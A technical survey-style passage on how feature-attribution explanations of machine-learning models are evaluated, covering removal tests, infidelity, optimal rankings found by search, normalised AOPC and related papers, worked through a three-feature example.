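With one feature in R, the first list is worse on comprehensiveness and better on sufficiency. With two features, it is better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that one explanation of an output can score better on one measure while the opposite explanation scores better on the other, so a report that gives only one measure at one cut-off leaves out much of the comparison.

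### Do the sizes add up?

A ranking test would give the same result for scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and (500, 500, 0.4). To test sizes, Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called sensitivity-n. Scores satisfy it for a given n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ sᵢ over the features in S = f(x) − f(x∖S)

With n = 1, this requires each score to equal the drop in output from removing that feature, so occlusion satisfies it by construction. With n equal to the total number of features, it is completeness, which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy. Satisfying it for one n guarantees little about the others. In the three-feature example, removing x1 and x2 lowers the output by 1, and removing either other pair lowers it by 0.4. The only scores that satisfy all three equations for n = 2 are (0.5, 0.5, −0.1), but x3's negative score is wrong because removing x3 always lowers the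 output.

No attribution method can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n on every model. Consider x1 OR x2, with both features at 1. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so n = 1 requires s1 = 0 and s2 = 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so n = 2 requires s1 + s2 = 1, which is impossible if both scores are 0.

The same argument works for any model. When n = 1, each feature's score must equal the fall in output from removing that feature alone. For larger n, the fall from removing any group must equal the sum of those single falls, which is possible only if no feature's effect depends on which others are present. With 20 features, the 20 scores would have to account for the removal of more than a million different groups.

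Ancona and colleagues state that the methods they studied all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model behaves linearly. The condition for a single method is slightly looser, because only the effects of the removals have to add up. For example, occlusion satisfies sensitivity-n for every n on the nonlinear function x1² + x2. Gradient times input fails on the same function because at (1, 1) it gives x1 a score of 2, while removing x1 lowers the output by 1.

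Since the property doesn't hold exactly in real networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how close the scores came to satisfying it. For each n, they removed 100 random groups of n features and computed the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the resulting falls in the output. Occlusion did best for small groups, but its correlation dropped steadily as the groups grew, and Integrated Gradients did better for large ones. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations at almost every n, because each word affected the output almost independently of the rest.

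The correlation is a weaker test than the definition, because it stays the same when the scores are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a constant. In the three-feature example, Integrated Gradients gives the three pairs summed scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, while removing them lowers the output by 1, 0.4 and 0.4. The correlation is exactly 1, although two of the sums are more than double the actual fall. For single removals, the same scores had a correlation of −1. Occlusion has a correlation of 1 for single features and −1 for pairs.

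### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error, which does take account of scale, and allow any kind of change to the input:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢ·sᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

I is a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. The first term is the drop in the model's output that the scores predict, and the bracket is the actual drop, so a lower result means a closer match. This version assumes that the scores are rates per unit of input. If they are contributions instead, Iᵢ in the first term becomes 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the rest.

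The tester's choice of distribution for I largely determines which method does best. The scores with the lowest infidelity are found by a least-squares regression of the falls in output on the changes in input. Yeh and colleagues proved that if I nudges one feature at a time, the best scores approach the gradient as the nudge shrinks. If I removes one feature at a time, the best contributions are the occlusion scores. If I removes groups of features with a particular set of weights, the best contributions are the Shapley values. If I always removes every feature, any complete method is optimal.

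In the three-feature example, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 over the three single removals, and Integrated Gradients has 0.167. If all seven possible removals count equally, occlusion has 0.286 and Integrated Gradients has 0.143. The lowest possible infidelity is then 0.089, from the scores (0.375, 0.375, 0.275). The score for x3 is too low, since removing x3 always lowers the output by exactly 0.4. The regression gives this lower score because it reduces the error from x1 and x2. The scores with the lowest infidelity can therefore be wrong about a feature even when its effect is simple.

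Yeh and colleagues removed square patches at random from small colour photographs and measured an infidelity of 16.03 for Integrated Gradients, 5.78 for SHAP and 2.27 for scores fitted to minimise the measure. The fitted scores were bound to have the lowest infidelity, so the comparison between Integrated Gradients and SHAP is more useful. Yeh and colleagues also showed 16 people explanations of two classifiers, one of which relied on a picture and the other on its caption. People identified the right source 88% of the time with the fitted scores, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with the gradient. That is encouraging, but the changes used for fitting removed either the half of the image with the picture or the half with the caption, which gave the fitted scores an advantage they would not have had if the tester didn't know where to look.

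Infidelity also takes a lot of computation, because it must be averaged over many random changes. Gevaert and colleagues use 1,000 changes per image, compared with 100 random groups for each sensitivity-n estimate. Before computing the error, they also multiply each method's scores by the best-fitting constant, as Yeh and colleagues suggest. This makes methods with different units comparable, but the error no longer measures whether the scores have the right absolute size.

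### Correcting for direction

Removal tests can penalise a score that correctly gives the model's slope. The earlier patient's body mass index is one unit below average, and its gradient score is the model's coefficient, +2. Setting the feature to the average to "remove" it raises it by one unit, so the output rises by 2. A deletion test treats a fall in output after a high-scored feature is removed as a success, so this rise counts against the score.

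Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found this effect in models of loan repayment and skin cancer. Under an ordinary removal test the gradient did barely better than random scores, even on linear models, where it describes the model's response exactly. Their remedy, Directed Prediction Change, uses the signs of the score and of the change. With falls counted as positive, each step contributes

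sign(sᵢ) · sign(xᵢ − bᵢ) · (output before the step − output after it)

For the patient, the signs are plus and minus and the fall is −2, so the step contributes +2. A score with the right sign now gets credit whether the feature started above or below its baseline. The test removes features in both orders, highest score first and lowest score first. It then measures the gap between the two curves, giving more weight to the early steps. On the linear loan model, the gradient did much better on this test than the other methods.

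The new test involves no random sampling, so it gives the same result every time. On the skin images it needed 40 runs of the model where infidelity needed 640, and it was 8.3 times faster on average, with a median of 9.9. Iselborn and colleagues argue that it measures the same property as infidelity with small random changes, but their evidence is mixed. Across explanation methods other than LIME, the rank correlation between the two tests was between −0.42 and −0.71 on the four models, where −1 would be perfect agreement because low infidelity is good. Across several hundred settings of LIME, it was −0.83 on the linear loan model but +0.70 on the neural network for the same data, which means the two tests tended to rank the settings in opposite orders on the neural network. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to outliers and the very narrow range of the infidelity values, which is plausible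 but doesn't establish that the new test is right.

The correction also applies only to sign. Each step still moves a feature all the way to its baseline. In the three-feature example, every feature starts above its baseline and the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) are all positive, so the correction changes nothing. The positive score for x1 goes unpenalised, although a slight change to x1 has no effect. Iselborn and colleagues suggest using smaller changes in future work. Until then, a user can test small changes with infidelity, which requires more runs.

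## What is the most sensitive way to attribute importance?

Removal tests and infidelity measures evaluate the scores that a method has already produced. Another approach is to start from the model and search for the direction, ranking or list of scores to which it responds most strongly. This search gives every method a target, but the target depends on which kind of input change is allowed.

### Tiny changes

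Write gᵢ for the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input x. For a small change h = (h1, …, hn) to the input,

change in output ≈ g1·h1 + g2·h2 + … + gn·hn

Doubling h doubles this sum, so "the change with the greatest effect" is defined only under a budget, a limit on the size of h. Three budgets are common, and the change with the greatest effect depends on which one we use.

Suppose first that the Euclidean length of h, √(h1² + … + hn²), is at most ε. The sum g1h1 + … + gnhn equals ‖g‖·‖h‖ times the cosine of the angle between g and h. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when h points the same way as g, so the gradient is the direction of greatest response. A step of length ε in that direction raises the output by ε·‖g‖.

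Suppose instead that each feature can move independently by up to ε. Each term gᵢ·hᵢ is then at most ε·|gᵢ|, reached when hᵢ is +ε for a positive derivative and −ε for a negative one. The best direction is therefore the sign vector of the gradient, and the output rises by ε·Σ|gᵢ|.

Finally, suppose the total size of the changes, |h1| + … + |hn|, is at most ε. Each unit of change to feature i produces a response of |gᵢ|, so the whole budget should go to the feature whose partial derivative is largest in absolute value. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) lists the same three pairs of budget and direction, since each leads to a different optimisation method.

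At the point (0.4, 0.4, 1), the three-feature example has the gradient (1, 1, 0.4), and the three answers are:

| Budget | Best direction | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of ε | (0.68, 0.68, 0.27) | 1.47ε |
| ε for each feature | (1, 1, 1) | 2.4ε |
| ε in total | all on x1, all on x2, or any split of the two | ε |

The last row has no single answer because x1 and x2 tie, and *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) shows that any mixture of tied features is equally good. In the middle row, x1 and x3 have the same entry, although x1 has two and a half times the effect of x3. A best direction therefore can't always be used as a list of scores.

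For tiny changes, the ranking by absolute gradient |gᵢ| that Simonyan and colleagues used is the most sensitive one under all three budgets, even though the most sensitive direction depends on the budget. If only the features in a set S may change, the greatest response is ε√(Σ gᵢ²) under the L2 budget, ε Σ |gᵢ| under the L∞ budget and ε max |gᵢ| under the L1 budget, with each expression taken over S. For every n, choosing the n features with the largest |gᵢ| maximises all three.

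The budget also has to account for units, since treating a change of one dollar like a change of one year makes little sense. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) explains that weighting the budget amounts to changing the coordinates. If each change is measured relative to the feature's typical spread σᵢ, the most sensitive ranking orders features by σᵢ·|gᵢ|. This ranking stays the same when an analyst switches from dollars to thousands of dollars, because σᵢ shrinks by the same factor that gᵢ grows.

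With larger changes, the right scores can depend on how the inputs are changed, even for a linear model. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score on a linear model when the test sets features to zero. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the plain gradient is optimal. Zeroing a feature moves the output by its coefficient times its value, whereas the noise moves every feature by the same amount on average, so only the coefficient matters. The same distinction applies to Ancona and colleagues' example of an investor with $100,000 in one fund and $1,000 in the other.

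### Removals

For removals, sensitivity can refer to sets or to rankings. The best set of n features is the one whose removal moves the output most. Taking a fall as the effect of interest,

best set of size n = the S with |S| = n that maximises f(x) − f(x∖S)

The best ranking is the order with the highest AOPC among all N! orders of the N features. Here are all six for the three-feature example, with the set sizes at which each order has removed the best set:

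| Order of removal | Falls after 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC | Best set at sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0, 1, 1.4 | 0.8 | 2, 3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0, 1, 1.4 | 0.8 | 2, 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.4, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.733 | 1, 3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0.4, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.733 | 1, 3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

AOPC ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 across rankings, with a mean of 0.711. No ranking removes the best set at every size because, as with the earlier budgets of one and two removals, the best single removal (x3, a fall of 0.4) is not in the best pair (x1 and x2, a fall of 1.0). Choosing the best set separately at each size would give an average fall of (0.4 + 1 + 1.4)/3 = 0.933, whereas the best ranking has an AOPC of only 0.8.

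A single ranking is the most sensitive at every set size when the best sets are nested, meaning that the best set of size n is contained in the best set of size n + 1 for every n. The ranking then lists the features in the order they join the best set. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) call this condition monotonicity and show that, when it holds, the ranking with the best area under the curve also gives the best set of every size.

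Additive models always meet the condition. If removing each feature lowers the output by a fixed amount, and these amounts add up, the best set of size n is the n features with the largest amounts. Some non-additive models also meet it. If the coefficient of x3 were 1.2 instead of 0.4, removing x3 would be the best single removal. Removing x3 and x1 would lower the output by 1.2, compared with 1.0 for x1 and x2, so the order x3, x1, x2 would be best at every size, even though x1 and x2 still interact.

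Møller and colleagues write the condition for sets of features that are kept, which changes the result. With the original coefficient, the best single feature to keep is x1 (or x2), which gives an output of 1, and the best pair is x1 and x3, which gives 1.4. These sets are nested, so the order x1, x3, x2 is best for insertion at every size, although it comes last on AOPC.

Interactions also determine how high the best ranking can score. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compare two functions of four on-off features, all equal to 1:

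f₃ = 0.7·(x1 OR x2) + 0.3·(x3 OR x4)

f₄ = 0.7·(x1 AND x2) + 0.3·(x3 AND x4)

With OR, the first removal doesn't change the output, and the best order has an AOPC of 0.6. With AND, one removal from each pair brings the output to zero, and the best order reaches 0.925. The worst order for f₄ scores 0.65, higher than the best order for f₃. An AOPC of 0.6 can therefore be the best possible score for one model and lower than the worst possible score for another.

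Finding the best ranking of N features takes less work than checking all N! orders. Twelve features have about 479 million orders, but the model's output depends only on which features are missing, so 2¹² = 4,096 runs of the model provide every output the search needs. A review of 50 words would need 2⁵⁰ runs, which is too many, so a researcher has to use an approximate method such as beam search.

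Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm will remove this obstacle in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies a closely related task, finding the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class whatever the other features do. For a perceptron, a linear model with a threshold, ranking the features by importance and checking the top k is enough. For a network with several layers, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP, and even checking one proposed set is hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that, for common neural networks, the task becomes NP-complete if the other features are set to a fixed baseline instead of taking any value. That is easier, but still impractical for large inputs in the worst case.

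Shapley values offer a cheaper route, and Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, work out what it gives up. They look for a set S that makes the output high when only S is kept and low when only the rest is kept:

maximise ½·[f(only S kept) − f(only the rest kept)]

They prove that ranking features by Shapley values gives the best set of every size for a linear approximation of the model, fitted to its outputs on all the subsets. How well the ranking does on the model itself depends on how closely the approximation fits. In the three-feature example, the order x1, x2, x3 happens to be best at every size for this combined aim on the model itself too. For removal alone, the order fails at the first step, because removing x1 doesn't change the model's output, while the linear approximation predicts a fall of 0.5.

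Li and colleagues also show a more general limit of Shapley values. With more than three features, there are always two feature sets that the scores cannot reliably rank on the combined aim. Across all possible models, no rule that uses only the scores can pick the better set more reliably than a coin toss, because N scores cannot preserve the model's 2ᴺ outputs, one for each set of features. For decision trees, Li and colleagues instead search for the best set directly by following gradients of the combined aim, and average those gradients into scores. On nine datasets, with 200 inputs for each tree, these scores clearly beat Shapley values and their relatives on insertion and were competitive on deletion.

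### Scores of the right size

A ranking of inputs doesn't measure how far the output will move. The natural choice for estimating the size of that change is the list of scores with the lowest infidelity, which one can derive with a little calculus.

Let zᵢ be 1 when feature i is missing and 0 when it is present, and let F be the resulting fall in output. The scores should minimise the average of (z1·s1 + … + zn·sn − F)². Setting the derivative with respect to each sᵢ to zero gives n equations:

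Σⱼ average(zᵢ·zⱼ)·sⱼ = average(zᵢ·F), for each i

These are the equations of an ordinary least-squares regression. Yeh and colleagues give the solution for any distribution of changes and interpret it as a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients.

In the three-feature example, the first term falls by 1 only if both x1 and x2 are missing, so F = z1·z2 + 0.4·z3. Suppose each feature goes missing independently with probability one half. RISE, a method for explaining images, draws its masks this way, according to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020). Then average(zᵢ²) is ½, average(zᵢ·zⱼ) is ¼, and the equations are

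½·s1 + ¼·s2 + ¼·s3 = 0.35

¼·s1 + ½·s2 + ¼·s3 = 0.35

¼·s1 + ¼·s2 + ½·s3 = 0.325

Their solution is (0.375, 0.375, 0.275), the same scores that had the lowest infidelity over the seven possible removals. The score for x3 is again below its true effect of 0.4.

The error comes from a missing constant. Infidelity compares F with the sum of the scores alone, so the fitted line has to pass through zero when nothing is removed. The true falls curve upwards, because removing x1 or x2 lowers the output only if the other is also removed. A straight line through zero predicts too large a fall for removing one of the pair and too small a fall for removing both, and the regression lowers x3's score to reduce the total error. If the regression can include a constant, it fits −0.25 and gives the same scores as LIME with equal weights, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which are right for x3. These are the Banzhaf values,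 which are similar to Shapley values but average a feature's effect over all subsets with equal weight. But adding up these scores without the constant gives a higher infidelity, 0.125 compared with 0.078 for the scores fitted without one.

The probability of removal matters as well. If it is p for every feature, the same equations give

s1 = s2 = p(1 + p)/(1 + 2p) and s3 = 0.4 − p²/(1 + 2p)

| Probability of removal | s1 and s2 | s3 |
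|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.392 |
| 0.4 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.111 |

When removals are rare, the scores approach those of occlusion because two features are seldom removed together. Feature x3 ranks first when p is below 0.4, and x1 and x2 rank first when it is above 0.4. All of these rankings are optimal, and which feature ranks first depends on the tester's choice of p.

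### Worst-case changes

Removal depends on a baseline, and Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, wanted to avoid one. If black stands for absence, a test that blackens pixels cannot register the importance of a black dog. They ask instead how small a change to a set of features can be and still flip the predicted class. For a set S,

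Robustness-S = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that x + δ gets a different class and δᵢ = 0 for every feature outside S

A low value means that slight changes to the features in S are enough to change the model's prediction, so a good explanation should rank those features highest. Hsieh and colleagues also run the reverse test, holding the top-ranked features fixed and letting the rest change. In that test, a high value indicates a good explanation.

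To apply this to the three-feature example, restrict the features to values between 0 and 1 and suppose the class flips when the output falls to some threshold:

| Features that may change | Smallest change, threshold 1.2 | Smallest change, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | impossible | impossible |
| x3 alone | 0.5 | impossible |
| x1 and x3 | 0.5 | impossible |
| x1 and x2 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
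| all three | 0.5 | 1.02 |

With a threshold of 1.2, x3 is the most important feature, and no other change improves on changing it alone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) states more generally that once a set contains every feature involved in the closest class-flipping change, adding more features cannot lower the value. With a threshold of 0.9, x1 and x2 become the most important pair. Both columns use the same function and input, so the ranking depends on the input's distance from the class boundary.

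Computing Robustness-S exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with an adversarial attack that follows the gradient for 100 steps and resets the features outside S after each. The size of any class-flipping change the attack finds is only an upper limit on the true value, because a smaller change may exist. Verification methods give a lower limit, but Hsieh and colleagues judged them too slow and too loose for their purpose.

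Finding the best set is also difficult. A greedy search starts with an empty set and keeps adding the feature that lowers Robustness-S most. At the 0.9 threshold, it would get stuck at the first step because no single feature can flip the class. In each round, Hsieh and colleagues' improved version, Greedy-AS, measures Robustness-S for 5,000 random sets and fits a regression with a constant to estimate how much each remaining feature adds on average when combined with others. It then adds the top 5% of features and repeats.

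They compared the methods on 100 examples each from collections of handwritten digits, photographs and questions posted to Yahoo. The figures are areas under the curve of Robustness-S as the set grows, so lower is better:

| Ranking | Digits | Photographs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 2.41 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 2.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 91.97 | 46.28 | 3.14 |
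| SHAP | 101.49 | 60.02 | 3.34 |
| Occlusion | 104.38 | 58.46 | 4.04 |
| Random order | 193.75 | 56.11 | 7.64 |

Greedy-AS also came first on all three collections when the top-ranked features stayed fixed. This is expected, because it searches for exactly what the test measures. The gradient's result is more informative. It comes within 4% of Greedy-AS on photographs, where SHAP and occlusion do worse than a random order. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the gradient benefits from having no baseline. The derivation for tiny changes suggests another reason. The test looks for small changes under a Euclidean budget, and the gradient gives the best ranking for those as long as the model is close to linear over that distance. The attack also follows gradients, which may bias the estimates in the gradient's favor.

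Plain greedy search scored 171.56 on digits, not far from random. A single round of the regression scored 83.59, so nearly all of the improvement on digits came from testing features in groups. Repeating the regression helped more on photographs, where it lowered the score from 47.07 to 43.97.

Greedy-AS also did well on a test it does not optimise. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced features with random values, Greedy-AS had the best insertion scores on all three datasets and the best deletion scores on two. SHAP had the best deletion score on photographs, and they attribute this to scattered pixels that disturb the network but mean nothing to a person. Even if they are right, a ranking that finds such pixels still reflects something true about the network.

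Later work has tried to replace the attack with a proof. *Don't Lie to Me!* (2022) uses verified limits on a network's output, which cover every change in a region, not only those tested by an attack. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) addresses one dangerous mistake at a time, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Its method ranks pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake, then searches for the longest run of top-ranked pixels for which a solver can prove that no change of up to ε to these pixels makes the wrong sign as likely as the right one. The guarantee holds only while all the other pixels stay fixed, and the ranking is still a heuristic.

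Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018), in *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, look for the largest ranges within which all the features can vary together without changing the class. A feature with a narrow range gets a high score. To make the search computable, they approximate the model linearly using its slopes at x, which gives a linear programme. With only two classes, the programme widens the ranges of the features with the flattest slopes first, so it largely reproduces the gradient's ranking. On 200 photographs of animals, greying out the lowest-scored half of the pixels changed few of the predictions.

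Another approach counts the changes that flip the class instead of measuring the smallest one. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes a classifier with three features in which changing any one feature never flips the class, so occlusion applied to the class label would score every feature zero. Changing the first and second features together can flip the class in one way, the first and third in four ways, and the second and third in two. The paper's Shapley-based score divides each count equally between the two features involved, for totals of 2.5, 1.5 and 3 before all three are scaled by the same factor. The third feature ranks highest because holding it fixed rules out the most ways of flipping the class.

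The most sensitive ranking can start with a feature that has no effect alone. Integrated Gradients ranks the features in the order x1, x2, x3, which reaches the best possible AOPC of 0.8. This order puts x1 above x3, even though removing x1 alone does not change the output. The score comes only from the second step on, when x2 is removed after x1 and the output falls by 1.

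## How far do common methods fall short of the best ranking found by search?

Checking every order is practical for three features, but a 19-word sentence has more than 10¹⁷ orders. Researchers therefore compare common methods with the best ranking a search can find.

### Beam search over rankings

Beam search builds a ranking one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising beginnings, where B is the beam size. To look for the highest AOPC, it works as follows:

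1. Remove each feature alone and record how far the output falls. Keep the B features with the largest falls, each as the beginning of a ranking.
2. Extend every beginning with each feature it doesn't yet contain. Remove all the features in the longer list, run the model, and add the new fall to the list's running total.
3. Keep the B lists with the highest totals and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lists contain all N features. The highest total divided by N is the AOPC of the ranking found.

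The method works because AOPC is an average of falls, and the fall after k removals depends only on the first k features. An unfinished ranking has therefore already earned part of its final score. In the three-feature example, a beam of 2 goes through these steps:

| Features ranked | Running totals | Lists kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x3: 0.4; x1: 0; x2: 0 | x3 and x1 (x2 ties with x1) |
| 2 | x1, x2: 1; x3, x1: 0.8; x3, x2: 0.8; x1, x3: 0.4 | x1, x2 and x3, x1 |
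| 3 | x1, x2, x3: 2.4; x3, x1, x2: 2.2 | x1, x2, x3 |

The result is 2.4/3 = 0.8, the best possible. A beam of 1, which is greedy search, keeps only x3 at the first step, so it never tries removing both x1 and x2 before x3 and ends with 2.2/3 = 0.733.

One search with beam size B over N words takes about B·N²/2 runs of the model, so finding both the highest and the lowest AOPC takes about B·N². For 50 words and a beam size of 5, that is 12,500 runs. Exhaustive search would have to compare 50! orders, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

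Beam search returns an actual ranking, so the true best AOPC is at least as high as the one it finds, and can be much higher. For example, a model might have 50 features, all equal to 1, and output (x1 OR … OR x10) plus 0.01 for each of the other 40. Removing x1 to x10 first gives an AOPC of 0.984, but the first nine removals don't change the output, so the running total stays at zero. Even a beam of 1,000 drops this ranking at the second step, because removing any of the other 40 features lowers the output slightly at once. The search returns a ranking with an AOPC of 0.264.

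For some problems, a theorem guarantees that greedy search gets at least 63% of the best possible value for a set of a given size. The theorem requires diminishing returns, meaning that a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the theorem does not cover the usual objective in searches over image regions. Up to constants, this objective is the combined aim of Li and colleagues, the output with only S kept minus the output with only the rest kept. Under this objective, a feature adds as much when it is added first as when it is added last, so if its gain can never grow, it must stay constant. Diminishing returns are therefore possible only when the features do not interact, and no search is needed in that case.

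### A sentiment classifier

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why researchers who judge explanations by a removal test don't search for the ranking that does best on it. They studied the language model RoBERTa, trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences averaged 19 words, and the test removed words by deleting them from the text.

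They used a beam of 100 to look for the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Both measures are averages over every cut-off here, so comprehensiveness is the AOPC under another name. The last column of this table gives each method's position between the random ranking (0%) and the searched one (100%):

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Position on comprehensiveness |
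|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 0.740 | 0.020 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 89% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 59% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 56% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 21% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0% |

LIME comes fairly close to the best ranking found by search, while the gradient gets only a fifth of the way there. Part of the gradient's shortfall arises because Zhou and Shah scored each word by the length of its gradient. Length has no sign, so a word that counts against the prediction can rank first, and deleting that word raises the output.

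The search was also fast. It reached 0.717 in 0.38 seconds per sentence with a beam of 1, and took 4.37 seconds with a beam of 100, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 gave most of the improvement.

No one knows how close 0.740 is to the true best, but there is good evidence that search can come close on shorter sentences. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, earlier searched for the best set of words at each of several sizes, without requiring the sets to form a ranking. Their method starts from ten random sets, swaps words in and out at random, and keeps any swap that improves the result. On the 500 shortest film-review sentences in their data, where they could check every possible set, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.28 points. The true best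 was 56.29, and LIME scored 52.42. Trying random sets gave 56.11, which suggests that finding a nearly optimal set is easy in texts this short.

Finding the best ranking by search is harder in long texts. In a dataset of factual claims paired with passages of about 300 words, the search scored 25.81 with 250 model runs per set and 37.72 with 1,000, while LIME scored 33.86. Hase and colleagues expected more runs to improve the search result, so the measured gap probably understates how far LIME falls short on long inputs.

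### Normalised AOPC

A search can also find the worst ranking, and the two limits together provide a scale. Edin and colleagues define the normalised AOPC of a ranking as

(AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

where the limits are the lowest and highest AOPC of any ranking for the same model and input. In the three-feature example they are 0.6 and 0.8, so the gradient's ranking gets (0.733 − 0.6)/0.2 = 0.667. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values get 1. The gradient's 0.667 is less impressive than it looks, because the average over all six rankings is 0.556.

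Edin and colleagues applied the measure to twelve language models and eight attribution methods. They used exhaustive search to find the limits for short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The upper limit on AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A raw AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues question the conclusions of eleven studies at leading venues that compared models on raw AOPC.

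On longer texts, they measured how well the rankings before and after normalisation agreed. In this table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
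| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| News articles (AG-News) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods, except for sufficiency on the sentence pairs. This pattern is expected because, for a single model and input, the formula subtracts the same number from every method's AOPC and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change which method does better. The order of methods can change only when a researcher averages over many inputs with different limits. A researcher choosing between LIME and SHAP for one model can therefore usually skip normalisation, but needs it to claim that one model is easier to explain than another.

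The normalised scores also show how large the shortfall can be. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, which traces a language model's output back through all its layers, scored highest of the eight methods. It scored 0.75 on a BERT model trained on film reviews but only 0.44 on a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that don't fit the methods' assumptions, but they did not test this.

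To choose a beam size, they start at 1 and keep doubling until the limits stay almost the same twice in a row. A beam of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, which needed 1,000 even though its articles are shorter than the Yelp reviews. They speculate that several words in a news article have to be removed together before the prediction changes. The three-feature example needs a beam of 2 for the same reason.

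The doubling rule tests whether the limits are stable, but stable limits can still be wrong. In the 50-feature model above, beams of 1, 2 and 4 all give an upper limit of 0.264, so the search would stop there and miss the true limit of 0.984. If the upper limit is too low, the normalised score is too high and can exceed 1. With a beam of 5, the computation took about a minute for a hundred-word text and ten minutes for 512 word pieces, BERT's maximum input length.

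### Searching and training on images

A photograph has too many pixels to search over all of them, so researchers divide it into regions. Gu and colleagues split 5,000 correctly classified photographs into 50 regions each and used greedy search to rank the regions for the model CLIP ViT-L/14. These rankings had an average insertion score of 0.824, compared with 0.676 for the best method that did not search, 0.636 for RISE and 0.440 for the gradient. Greedy search needed 1,736 runs of the model per photograph, while RISE needed 5,000. A faster version, which stops re-testing regions that look unpromising, scored 0.799 with 872 runs.

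These gaps are much wider than LIME's gap on the film reviews, and greedy search may not have found the best ranking. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) tries to improve on greedy search by first choosing a promising group of regions, then letting the search order the rest. *Less is More* (2025) builds the ranking from both ends, picking the most useful region and one of the least useful in each round, but the computation still grows with the square of the number of regions.

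Another option is to train a network to predict the best ranking, which replaces a separate search for each image with a single training run. Møller and colleagues developed one such method, called Ra-NEM. A second network takes the classifier's internal representations of an image as input and gives every pixel a score. Each training step picks a random number k, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the k top-scoring pixels. It replaces the other pixels with black, blur or noise and runs the classifier, which stays fixed, on the result. The second network is then adjusted to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full image.

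Because k is random, the average result over many steps estimates the average height of the whole insertion curve. A pixel is either in the top k or not, so a slight change in its score usually has no effect, and the gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Ra-NEM therefore uses the exact top-k selection when it runs the classifier and a smooth S-shaped approximation when it computes the gradients.

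Møller and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers. The figures are the insertion average minus the deletion average, so higher is better:

| Ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
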